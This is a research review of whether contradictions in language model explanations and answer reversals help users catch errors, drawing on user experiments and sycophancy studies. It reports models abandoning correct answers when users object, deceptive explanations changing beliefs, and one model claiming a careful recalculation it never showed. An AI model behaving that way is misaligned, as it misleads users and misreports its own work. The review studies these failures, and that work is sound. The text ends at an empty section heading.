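# Inconsistencies in language model explanations and whether they help users catch errors

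## What counts as an inconsistency and how reliance is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually add reasons, figures and examples to their answers, and people who cannot check an answer itself often judge it by these additions. Sometimes the additions do not fit the answer. One ChatGPT response included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of over 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the continent. By these figures, Brazil has just under half of the population, so a reader who does the division can tell that something is wrong without looking anything up.

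The response comes from an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), for which Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain why the wrong answer was correct. They note that simply asking the question produced similar responses. Inconsistencies like this one interest researchers because they might serve as a warning that is already in the response. If people who notice them accept fewer wrong answers, an interface could point them out or even search for them. But people may also reject correct answers.

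Here, as in Kim and colleagues' work, *explanation* means the supporting details that a model gives for its answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached that answer.

### Why models produce statements that disagree

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then computes the next set of probabilities from the text with that token added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, gives this random choice, called sampling, as the ordinary reason ChatGPT answers the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6 as the opening word and "no" 0.4. Of ten people who ask,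 about six will get "yes" and about four "no", each followed by reasons for that answer.

Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time but often does not. Willison (2025), quoting the laboratory's article, attributes this mainly to the number of requests a server handles together, which varies with its load. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a tiny rounding difference in the first tokens of a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can grow into a different chain of reasoning. Some models, such as GPT-5, have no temperature setting (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026).

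Randomness explains why a model gives different answers on different occasions, but a model could write the Brazil response even at temperature zero. Kim and colleagues explain the inconsistency by noting that developers do not train models to produce only statements that are logically consistent with each other. ChatGPT usually puts the answer before the supporting details, so the "yes" is already written when the population figures appear, and nothing in the process requires the model to divide one figure by the other. The figures were probably roughly right because they appear in so much written material, while the "yes" came out because it was requested in the prompt. A model that reasons at length before answering may catch the contradiction in its draft, but it is not guaranteed to.

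### Three forms of inconsistency

An *inconsistency* is a set of statements by a model that cannot all be true. An inconsistency within one response, as in the Brazil case, is an *internal contradiction*. The answer may conflict with the explanation, or two parts of the explanation may conflict with each other.

A *reversal* is a change of answer within a conversation, after the user asks again or objects. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks where the Taj Mahal is, gets the correct answer, and replies "Are you sure?". The model then apologises and says the building is in Australia. A reversal can also replace a wrong answer with a right one.

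*Disagreement across samples* is inconsistency between *samples*, which are responses that a model generates independently to the same question, as if each came from a new chat. If the model answers that most South Americans live in Brazil in three samples out of five but not in the other two, the samples disagree. They also disagree when all five give the same answer but their explanations cannot all be true. Ordinary users ask once and read one response, so they see this disagreement only if an interface displays several samples.

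All three forms occur only when the model fails to repeat itself faithfully. A *consistent error* is a wrong answer that the model gives every time, with nothing visible to contradict it, so showing users inconsistencies can't help them catch it.

Not every difference between responses is an inconsistency, and an interface that flagged every difference would flag nearly everything. Kim and colleagues also had ChatGPT explain why the right answer to the Brazil question was correct, and that response gave the continent's population as about 440 million, while the other gave around 430 million. Both are round estimates, so a reader who treats the gap as a warning is reacting to noise. It is also not an inconsistency if one response mentions Brazil's land area and another leaves it out. Responses vary considerably in form too. Before the researchers imposed a length limit, ChatGPT's responses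 to their questions ran from 48 to 213 words.

Inconsistencies are also different from *opposing explanations*, which someone gets on purpose by asking a model to argue for different answers to the same question. The two Brazil responses are an example, although each participant saw at most one of them. We can't tell from their disagreement how sure the model was, because it was prompted to argue for different answers.

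A real inconsistency guarantees that at least one statement in a response is false, but the false statement may not be the answer. For example, a response could correctly deny that two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but mistakenly give Brazil 313 million of the continent's 430 million people. Those figures imply 73%. The contradiction is as obvious as in the real case, and a reader who follows the arithmetic will abandon a right answer. Whether inconsistencies are useful warnings therefore depends on how often they accompany wrong answers compared with right ones, and on what people do when they see them.

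### Accepting and rejecting an answer

Most experiments measure reliance by *acceptance*, which means that the user's final answer matches the model's. Users can accept or reject an answer that is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's answer is right** | Appropriate acceptance: the user ends up right | Underreliance: the user passes up a right answer |
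| **Model's answer is wrong** | Overreliance: the user ends up wrong | Appropriate rejection: the user avoids the model's error |

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. With more options it only means avoiding one particular mistake.

Acceptance defined this way does not measure influence. A user who already believed that most South Americans live in Brazil counts as accepting a model's "yes", even though the model didn't change their mind. Some experimenters therefore ask users for an answer before showing them the model's, and report the *switch fraction*, the share of users who started with a different answer and ended with the model's. If a study records only final answers, readers cannot tell which users were persuaded and which already agreed.

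Overreliance may not always be a mistake on the user's part. Passi and colleagues repeat an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time has help from a system that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the system is plainly sensible, yet in the rare case when it errs, the decision falls under overreliance in the table. Fok and Weld call this way of scoring *outcome-graded*. *Strategy-graded* scoring is based instead on whether the system could be expected to do better than the user. Nearly all experiments use outcome-graded scoring, which works well enough for comparing two displays because both groups see the same answers, but is a poor basis for calling users careless. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) treats this as a central obstacle in the field and avoids it by giving people advice that was usually wrong, so that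 deferring to it could not be explained as sensible delegation.

### Why lower trust is not enough

A drop in acceptance can leave users with fewer correct answers. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and users accept 90% of its answers whether right or wrong. They end up with 74 correct answers, 72 from accepting right answers and 2 from rejecting wrong ones. Now suppose a warning makes them accept only 70%, again regardless of correctness. Overreliance (accepting wrong answers) falls from 18 cases to 14, which looks like an improvement if it is the only measure reported. But underreliance (rejecting right answers) rises from 8 cases to 24, and the total of correct answers falls to 62.

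A useful signal has to lower users' acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones. How much more depends on how often the model is right. A signal that makes users doubt every answer equally doesn't help them tell which answers to doubt.

A person can doubt an AI's answer and still use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advisers, distinguishes three things that studies often conflate: skepticism (recognising that a response may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). The review describes one intervention that made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation. In another study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change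 medical students' use of its diagnostic advice. So even if a questionnaire showed that users trust a model less after seeing it contradict itself, that would not establish that they make better decisions.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Recent experiments find high rates of overreliance, though the rates depend heavily on the questions. Kim and colleagues' 308 participants accepted wrong answers in 68.2% to 82.8% of cases, depending on what accompanied the answer, and right ones in 67.2% to 79.9%. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly unaided, so many participants probably leaned towards the wrong answer before they read anything. The similar acceptance rates therefore don't necessarily show that participants couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. In a smaller study in the same paper, 16 people questioned ChatGPT freely.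 Its first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of these the participant's final answer matched the error.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had altered it to answer wrongly about half the time, according to the news report *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026). Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* reports that across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people accepted the faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. A person can solve these problems with pencil and paper, so lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for accepting wrong answers than it would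 be with obscure trivia.

Motivation helps somewhat. In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned a 20-cent bonus for a correct response and learned immediately whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% among participants without the bonus and feedback. Even with the bonus and feedback that could reveal the chatbot's mistakes, they failed to reject more than half of the faulty advice.

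What people do on the way to accepting an error is the subject of Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They had 77 participants work with a chatbot built on GPT-4, into which they had planted plausible misinformation. There were three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

- ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without, where the chatbot defended a ranking that the researchers had scrambled
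- summarising a 700-word article about sneezing, with 11 planted errors (in one, a sneeze flushes out "cells" where the article had "particulates")
- planning a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 planted errors such as false admission prices

For the article and trip tasks, overreliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking task, it was how much further the participant's ranking was from the experts' with the chatbot than without it. Participants did significantly worse with the chatbot's help than alone. Neither measure is an acceptance rate as the table uses the term, since a participant could keep some errors and remove others.

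A browser extension logged every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste. The researchers cut the logs into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a computer to group similar sequences. They kept the 54 of 154 groups whose overreliance scores held up on data set aside for testing, and 18 of those had scores clearly above or below the rest. They found five patterns. On the trip task, heavy overreliers pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs, while light overreliers pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. Light overreliers also tended to scroll through the task before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, light overreliers read the chatbot's response once and then ranked the items on their own, while heavy overreliers returned to the response for every item. When summarising, heavy overreliers moved large blocks of text, while light overreliers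 corrected individual words.

These are correlations, and some rest on few people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit alone could have pushed participants towards copying.

The fifth pattern bears most directly on inconsistency. Nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long while, then typed and retyped follow-ups to the chatbot, which included asking why salt tablets are useful and objecting that there is no air on the moon. They had noticed that something was off but still scored high on overreliance. One wrote that he or she had discussed the disagreement with the chatbot and "it convinced me". The researchers read this as doubting the chatbot without checking elsewhere, which seems a little harsh, since the ranking task did not allow outside sources. The chatbot had instructions to stand by its ranking and supply convincing justifications, so asking again could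 only produce more arguments for a consistent error. Liu and colleagues defend this as realistic, arguing that even the best models often stick to a mistaken first response when users challenge them.

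## Contradictions inside a single explanation

When participants questioned Liu and colleagues' chatbot, it only gave them more arguments for the same mistake. A response that contradicts itself, however, already contains evidence against its answer. The larger experiment by Kim and colleagues tests most directly whether readers use that evidence. It followed a small study in which ChatGPT users had treated inconsistencies as a sign of unreliability.

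### The experiment with Theta

The 308 participants were adults in the United States, recruited in August 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin have a higher percentage of water. With each question they saw a response from "Theta", which the instructions described as an internet-connected prototype that used technology similar to ChatGPT's. Theta did not exist, and the researchers had prepared all the responses in advance, which let them control what participants read.

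They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable links to sources. This made 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of response. Each participant saw one of each kind, randomly matched to questions, so one person might see a wrong answer about lungs with no explanation or links while another saw the right answer with both.

Participants then gave their own answer, said how confident they were, and rated the response. They could click the links but were told not to search the internet. They could write a follow-up question, though Theta never replied. Nobody told them that half of Theta's answers were wrong, or whether they had got a question right. The researchers didn't ask participants for an answer before showing them Theta's, so the experiment gives acceptance rates but no switch fraction.

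The researchers wrote 32 questions based on facts in two *Weird But True* books by National Geographic Kids, tried them on 50 people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. For each question, they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, write one paragraph of at most 180 words on why the right answer was correct and another on why the wrong answer was. They made the versions without an explanation by deleting everything after the answer. The links came from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models.

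The table shows how often participants accepted each kind of response. The last column shows the average share of participants' final answers that were correct, given that Theta was right half the time.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
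| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

### Explanations make right and wrong answers more convincing

When there were no links, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. The increase for wrong answers is small enough that it could be chance. But explanations also raised acceptance of wrong answers when there were links, from 68.2% to 76.9%. The combined increase, from 73.2% to 79.9%, is harder to attribute to chance.

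Participants gave explanations without links almost the same ratings whether the answer was right or wrong. On a seven-point scale of agreement that the response offered good justification for its answer, the averages were 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Adding an explanation also reduced how often participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71.4% to about 28% of right answers and from 65.3% to about 28% of wrong ones.

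*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also reports that explanations often make a system seem more reliable, even when they are incorrect. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) report in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. If explanations generally make errors more persuasive, a contradiction has to counteract that effect to help users catch the error.

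### Three responses that contradicted themselves

After preparing the responses, Kim and colleagues checked every pair of statements in each one to see whether both could be true. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, compared with none of the 12 for right answers.

One response about Brazil's share of South America's population calls the country's 213 million people "a significant majority" of the continent's 430 million. That is slightly less than half, but a reader will notice the mistake only by comparing the numbers.

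The response about water ranks skin above lungs by percentage of water, then gives figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Readers can see this contradiction without doing arithmetic, but the explanation also includes a justification for it. It describes the lung figure as "relative to their tissue composition" and skin as higher in "total water content relative to their mass". The percentages already measure water content relative to mass, so this distinction doesn't resolve the contradiction. But it sounds technical, and a reader in a hurry could easily take it as a reason to ignore the 83%.

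In the third case, the question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Theta answered yes, but then wrote in its explanation that echidnas also lay eggs, and concluded that all mammals give birth to live young "excluding monotremes", the group that contains both animals. The conclusion no longer supports the answer, because it excepts a whole group rather than one species. A reader who doesn't know what an echidna is might not notice the contradiction.

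In all three responses, the detail that conflicts with the answer is true, and a reader who relied on it instead of the opening sentence could have worked out the right answer. ChatGPT's explanation of why lungs are the correct answer contains nearly the same figures, 80–85% for lungs and 64% for skin.

### Seven in ten accepted the answer anyway

Participants saw a wrong answer with an explanation 616 times. In 155 of these cases, the explanation was one of the three contradictory ones, and participants accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time. In the other 461 cases, the explanation was consistent, and they accepted the wrong answer 83.3% of the time (p = .002 for the difference). The questions had only two possible answers, so accuracy was 30.3% with an inconsistent explanation and 16.7% with a consistent one.

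This is an improvement, but participants still accepted most of the answers that their own explanations contradicted, about 108 of 155. If they had accepted these at the same rate as wrong answers with consistent explanations, they would have accepted about 129. The contradictions may therefore have prevented about 21 errors in the 616 cases where someone saw an explanation for a wrong answer. The total is so low partly because three quarters of the explanations for wrong answers contained no contradiction.

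Kim and colleagues also write in their introduction that people relied less on wrong answers with inconsistent explanations than on wrong answers with no explanation, but the evidence for this is much weaker. People accepted an average of 73.2% of wrong answers that had no explanation, only 3.5 points more than when the explanation was inconsistent, and the text gives no p-value for the difference. A rough calculation that treats every response as independent puts the true effect of an inconsistent explanation between a 12-point decrease and a 5-point increase in acceptance. It is safer to conclude that a contradiction removes the extra persuasiveness that an explanation gives a wrong answer. It is unclear whether a contradiction also makes people more careful than they would be with no explanation.

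Many people may have accepted these answers because they never noticed the contradictions. At the end of the study, 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its responses were contradictory, and several described the Brazil case. At most 155 participants can have seen a contradictory explanation, and by chance about 140 would have seen at least one. The 19 are probably an undercount, since the researchers asked only for one to three sentences on why people had given a different answer from Theta's. But participants rejected Theta's answer in about 47 of the contradictory responses, and some of them would have rejected it anyway.

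The ratings are consistent with participants often missing the contradictions or not minding them much. Participants rated the justification in contradictory responses 5.13 out of 7 on average, which is still favourable, though significantly lower than the 5.59 for consistent explanations. Wrong answers without an explanation averaged about 3.4, so participants generally considered a self-contradictory explanation much better support than none. There was also no significant difference in how long participants spent on the question or how often they clicked a link, so there is no sign that contradictions led them to check more.

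Someone who noticed the conflict could still have accepted the answer, perhaps because they already believed it or assumed that the detail was the mistake. Kim and colleagues suggest software that detects and highlights inconsistencies. This would help people who had missed the conflict, but perhaps not people who had seen it and sided with the answer. Their experiment can't separate the two groups because they did not ask participants whether they had noticed any inconsistency.

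### Did the contradictions cause the drop?

The researchers randomly assigned people to see explanations or links, but they acknowledge that they used the inconsistencies ChatGPT happened to produce instead of assigning those at random too. All 155 cases therefore come from the same three questions, about 52 from each, and any other peculiarity of those questions could have affected the result. Perhaps people found it easier to believe that a cockroach went to space before a jellyfish than that skin is wetter than lungs, regardless of the explanation.

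The main analysis allowed each question to have its own typical acceptance rate, but the analysis of inconsistencies, as Kim and colleagues describe it, simply compared averages. One of the three questions could explain the whole gap by itself only if people accepted its wrong answer about 43% of the time and the other two at the usual 83%, which would be very unusual. But the gap could also arise if the wrong answers to all three were moderately less believable than the rest, which is plausible with so few questions.

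The same three wrong answers also appeared without explanations. If people accepted them about as often as the other nine when no explanation was shown, differences between the questions would be an unlikely cause, but the paper doesn't report these rates separately. A new experiment could go further and write two versions of each response, for example one that gives Brazil 313 million people and one that gives it 213 million.

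Even that would leave some doubt about how contradictions work, because only the version with 213 million contains a true fact that answers the question. Participants who rejected the Brazil answer may have become suspicious of Theta, or they may have learned Brazil's share of the population from the response. In the second case, the drop is little evidence that contradictions warn readers. A response with two different population figures for Brazil, both below two thirds of the continent's total, would give readers reason to doubt it but no new reason to prefer either answer. The experiment did not test that kind of inconsistency.

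### What happens to right answers

None of the explanations for right answers contained an inconsistency, so the experiment could not measure whether people reject a right answer when its explanation contains one. This is the biggest gap in the evidence. The drop from 83.3% to 69.7% shows at most that contradictions reduce overreliance, which is not enough to make them a useful signal.

Kim and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies may occur less naturally when the answer is correct. This is plausible, since true details don't conflict with a true answer, but 12 responses are too few to establish it. If the three contradictions had been distributed at random among the 24 explanations, all three would have been in explanations of wrong answers about 11% of the time. Finding none in the 12 explanations of correct answers is also compatible with a true rate of around one in five.

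The explanation for one correct answer came close to contradicting itself. The question was whether our eyes have more than a million moving parts, and the correct answer, according to the researchers, was yes. In ChatGPT's explanation, each component "may not be a moving part per se", but together the components bring the number of moving parts above a million. Because of the word "may", this is arguably not a strict contradiction. Still, a careful reader could reasonably have rejected the answer and would then have been marked wrong.

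The way the researchers obtained the wrong answers could also make contradictions look like a better warning than they are. ChatGPT had to argue for an answer that someone else had chosen, so it could combine a false answer with correct facts. When a model makes a mistake on its own, the supporting details may be wrong in a way that fits the mistake. This happened even in some of the requested responses. To support the claim that gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans, ChatGPT gave 3,000 to 4,000 for gorillas and 1,000 to 2,000 for humans. That response is false but contains no contradiction, and ChatGPT described the densities as similar when it argued for the opposite answer. Kim and colleagues got similar responses by asking directly, which is some reassurance, but they don't report how many of those contained contradictions.

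### Conditions that made contradictions easier or harder to use

Each response was a single paragraph on an everyday subject, and Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the inconsistencies. They add that a contradiction might have little or no effect in a long or technical response. The instructions had also warned everyone that Theta's responses might be "inaccurate, incomplete, and inconsistent, even when they sound convincing". It is a little discouraging that seven in ten participants still accepted the contradictory answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) did find, in a follow-up study with 604 people, that a similar kind of introduction, short videos about language models, had some effect on how people relied on the models' responses.

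Other conditions made it harder for participants to catch errors. They accepted answers without explanations more often when the answers were wrong (78.2%) than when they were right (67.2%), probably because the questions were ones that most people get wrong. A contradiction might change more minds on questions where people have no opinion. Participants also had little reason to try hard, since they earned $3.75 whether or not their answers were correct. They typically spent about a minute on each question.

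Theta was right only half the time, far less often than current models are on ordinary factual questions. Kim and colleagues chose this rate so that they could compare equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and they leave open whether a more accurate system would have the same effects. Users accustomed to good answers might read explanations less closely, or give the model the benefit of the doubt when something doesn't add up. They might instead notice contradictions more because they are rare, and the experiment doesn't indicate which is more likely.

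### Links to sources did better in the same experiment

When answers had no explanation, adding links reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. A useful signal should have both effects. The evidence for links is also stronger than the evidence for contradictions, because the researchers assigned links at random and tested them with both right and wrong answers.

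Links helped less when there was already an explanation. They lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9% and barely changed acceptance of right answers. Users got the most final answers right with links alone, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If acceptance rates stayed the same, users would do better with both an explanation and links than with links alone when the model was right more than about 57% of the time. If it was right 80% of the time, 68.5% of users' final answers would be correct with both, compared with 65.1% with links alone.

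Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people clicked in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the model's answer was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with, so this comparison doesn't show how much reading the sources helped. After opening at least one source, they still kept the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the researchers had found that the sources were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. Links in actual products can be irrelevant or fake, and Kim and colleagues warn that such links might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

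## Answers that change when the user asks again or objects

Participants in the Theta experiment never got replies to their follow-up questions. In an ordinary chat, they could have asked about the 83% or the 213 million, and a changed answer might have exposed the error. Kim and colleagues watched people question ChatGPT this way in a small study before the experiment.

### Sixteen people questioning ChatGPT

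In June 2024, 16 people each used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer three questions while thinking aloud on a video call. One question was general, one was about health or law (for example, whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado), and one was mathematical. Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the internet themselves.

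This produced 48 first-round tasks. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 and wrong in 13, and in one task it initially gave no answer. Participants ended up with ChatGPT's answer in 33 of the 34 tasks where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7 on average) as when they accepted a right one (5.97).

Some participants did notice when ChatGPT changed its answer, and they often responded by asking more questions. One had to find out whether Tesla's first car debuted before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008, then to 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the two dates lead to opposite answers. The participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and got the question right. The change alone could not have shown which answer was correct, because Tesla unveiled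 the car in 2006 and began delivering it in 2008.

In a second round, participants tried the same questions again with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". Participants ran out of time on one task. In 44 of the other 47, the final answer stayed the same. Confidence rose in 19 tasks, fell in 8 and did not change in 20. Some participants said they became more confident because ChatGPT kept giving the same answer, and others said they became less confident because it changed its answer. Whether these reactions make sense depends on how often ChatGPT repeats right answers and wrong answers when asked again.

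### Why asking again is not like taking a fresh sample

When a user asks again in the same chat, the model's input already includes its first answer, so it tends to repeat that answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this effect with arithmetic puzzles in which a model tracks two counters through many rounds and decides whether one of them ends above or below a threshold. On the longest puzzles they used for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fresh sample would have differed from the first answer 27% to 41% of the time. But when the researchers merely asked for a final answer in the same chat, these models changed theirs in at most 1.1% of cases.

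A repeated answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) put 200 trivia questions to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then asked it to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong. Five right answers became wrong, and no wrong answer became right. The model repeated 67 of the 81 wrong answers exactly. With a shorter request, "Again, briefly", 12 right answers became wrong and 4 wrong ones became right. If ChatGPT behaves at all similarly, the participants who took comfort from repetition would also have received many repeated wrong answers.

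Language models tend to give way to users who disagree with them. This tendency, which researchers call *sycophancy*, can reverse even an answer that the model would give in every fresh sample. In one of Huang and Zhang's examples, Claude Sonnet 5 judged someone who poured water on an open wound to remove bacteria. It called this morally acceptable in all 21 samples. After the line "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong", it changed its verdict to "wrong". Without that line, and with everything else the same, the verdict did not change.

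Models give way more readily when they are unsure. Across ten models, the same kind of line had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on moral questions where a model's sampled answers were divided than on questions where they all agreed. A reversal can therefore reflect the model's uncertainty, but a user can't tell how much of it was due to the objection.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work in attributing sycophancy to training on human ratings, where raters favoured agreeable answers over correct ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) questions that explanation.

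Users can also supply the model's new answer when they object. When Tran told Qwen2.5-7B "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative, 71 of the 119 right answers became wrong and 12 of the 81 wrong ones became right. When he stated the correct answer instead, 57 of the wrong ones became right, and when he stated a plausible wrong answer, 77 of the right ones became wrong. In Gupta and colleagues' tests of three small open models, naming an answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. A user who asks "Wasn't it 2006?" and is told 2006 may have learned little more than that the model accepted the suggestion.

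### How often right and wrong answers change

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran an early large study called the FlipFlop experiment. They gave ten models seven sets of classification tasks, such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions. After each answer, they sent one of five challenges and recorded whether the model changed its answer. The models always generated the most probable token, so random sampling can't account for the changes.

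Across 67,640 conversations, models changed 46% of their answers on average when challenged, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Every model changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but the gap was usually modest. When asked "Are you sure?", models changed 24.8% of right answers and 36.4% of wrong ones. When told "I don't think so, are you sure?", they changed 54.4% of right answers and 68.9% of wrong ones. GPT-4, the most accurate of the ten models, changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones across all five challenges.

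More recent models also abandon right answers. In *Who Flips?*, after a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed it an argument for a wrong option, without saying that anyone disagreed. GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4% of its right answers, and the rates for the seven models ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%. These tests covered only right answers, so they can't show whether the models would have changed wrong ones more often.

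Huang and Zhang's arithmetic puzzles do allow that comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by working the problem out again. It wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% of its replies to four of the six civil objections the researchers tried. About 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a step-by-step solution they had prepared, either correct or with an error in one round. When asked "Are you sure?", Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 38% of the wrong solutions and 4% of the correct ones. When told "I don't think your answer is right", it abandoned 57% of the wrong solutions and 6% of the correct ones.

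Those favourable figures depend partly on the written steps. When the researchers supplied only the counter's final value and the answer, objections raised the rate at which Sonnet 4.6 abandoned right answers by 17 to 32 points, compared with 4 to 6 points when they supplied the full solution. The model was also less likely to correct a wrong answer that came with a complete but faulty solution than one that came with only a value.

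Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones when the user confidently stated the opposite answer. The gap was 16.5 points after allowing for changes that happened without an objection. In one puzzle, the counter ended at 87 and the threshold was 93.5. Haiku first gave the counter's value as 93, which was wrong, but correctly concluded that it was below the threshold. After the objection, Haiku announced a careful recalculation but showed none, and gave 94, which is above the threshold. To a user, this would look much like a model correcting its own mistake.

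The comparison does not include the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly all the puzzles in a trial, and the researchers did not test GPT-6 Astra on the puzzles. Astra did answer their moral questions, which they did not score as right or wrong, and it changed its first verdict only 2 times in 24,000. But *FIGS* (2026), which tested eight models, including Astra, in longer conversations, found that current models were still often sycophantic without a special instruction to prioritise accuracy.

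### What a user can infer from a reversal

A model can be more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, and yet most of the answers it changes can be right, because it gave more right answers to begin with. For example, a model with GPT-4's rates from the FlipFlop experiment might answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. If a user challenged every answer, the model would change about 83 of the right ones (10.4% of 800) and 61 of the wrong ones (30.3% of 200). Of the 144 changed answers, 83 (58%) would have been right. Of the answers the model kept, about 84% would be right.

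A reversal should lower the user's confidence in the first answer from 80% to 58%, but the first answer is still more likely to be right than the new one. A user who always took the model's latest answer would have at most 778 right answers instead of 800, even if every wrong answer the model changed became right.

The table applies the same calculation to other measured rates, again for a model that is right 80% of the time. The first three rows use figures from Laban and colleagues, and the last two use figures from Huang and Zhang's prepared solutions.

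| Model and objection | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Chance that the first answer was right, after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models from 2023, "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | 73% |
| Ten models from 2023, "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | 76% |
| GPT-4, all five challenges | 10.4% | 30.3% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, "Are you sure?" | 4% | 38% | 30% |
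| Claude Sonnet 4.6, "I don't think your answer is right" | 6% | 57% | 30% |

At Sonnet 4.6's rates, a reversal is a useful warning. When asked "Are you sure?", the model would abandon 32 right answers and correct 76 wrong ones, so a user who followed its latest answer would end up with 844 right answers instead of 800. But this advantage disappears if the model is accurate enough. If it started with 950 right answers out of 1,000, it would abandon 38 of them and correct only 19 wrong ones, so the first answer would be right in two thirds of reversals.

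Let *p* be the chance that the first answer is right, *w* the share of wrong answers that change, and *r* the share of right answers that change. When a model changes its answer, the first answer is more likely wrong than right only if *w*/*r* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For Sonnet 4.6 after "Are you sure?", *w*/*r* is 9.5, so this holds only if the model's first answers are right less than about 90% of the time. For GPT-4, the threshold is about 74%.

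These calculations assume that the user challenges every answer. Real users are more likely to object when something seems wrong, so the answers they challenge may be right less often than the model's answers in general. A reversal would then more often mean that the first answer was wrong. But a user with a common misconception will object to right answers in particular, and a sycophantic model will abandon some of them. Users can't easily look up the rates for their own model and question, and the rates vary with the wording of the objection. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that simple objections produced the highest rate of changes from wrong to right, while objections with citations produced the highest rate from right to wrong.

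Developers could train models to yield to users less often, but reversals would become more informative only if the models still corrected their mistakes. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that they may not. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, tested seven assistants and found that a model that readily changes its answer does not necessarily accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones.

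### What people do after a reversal

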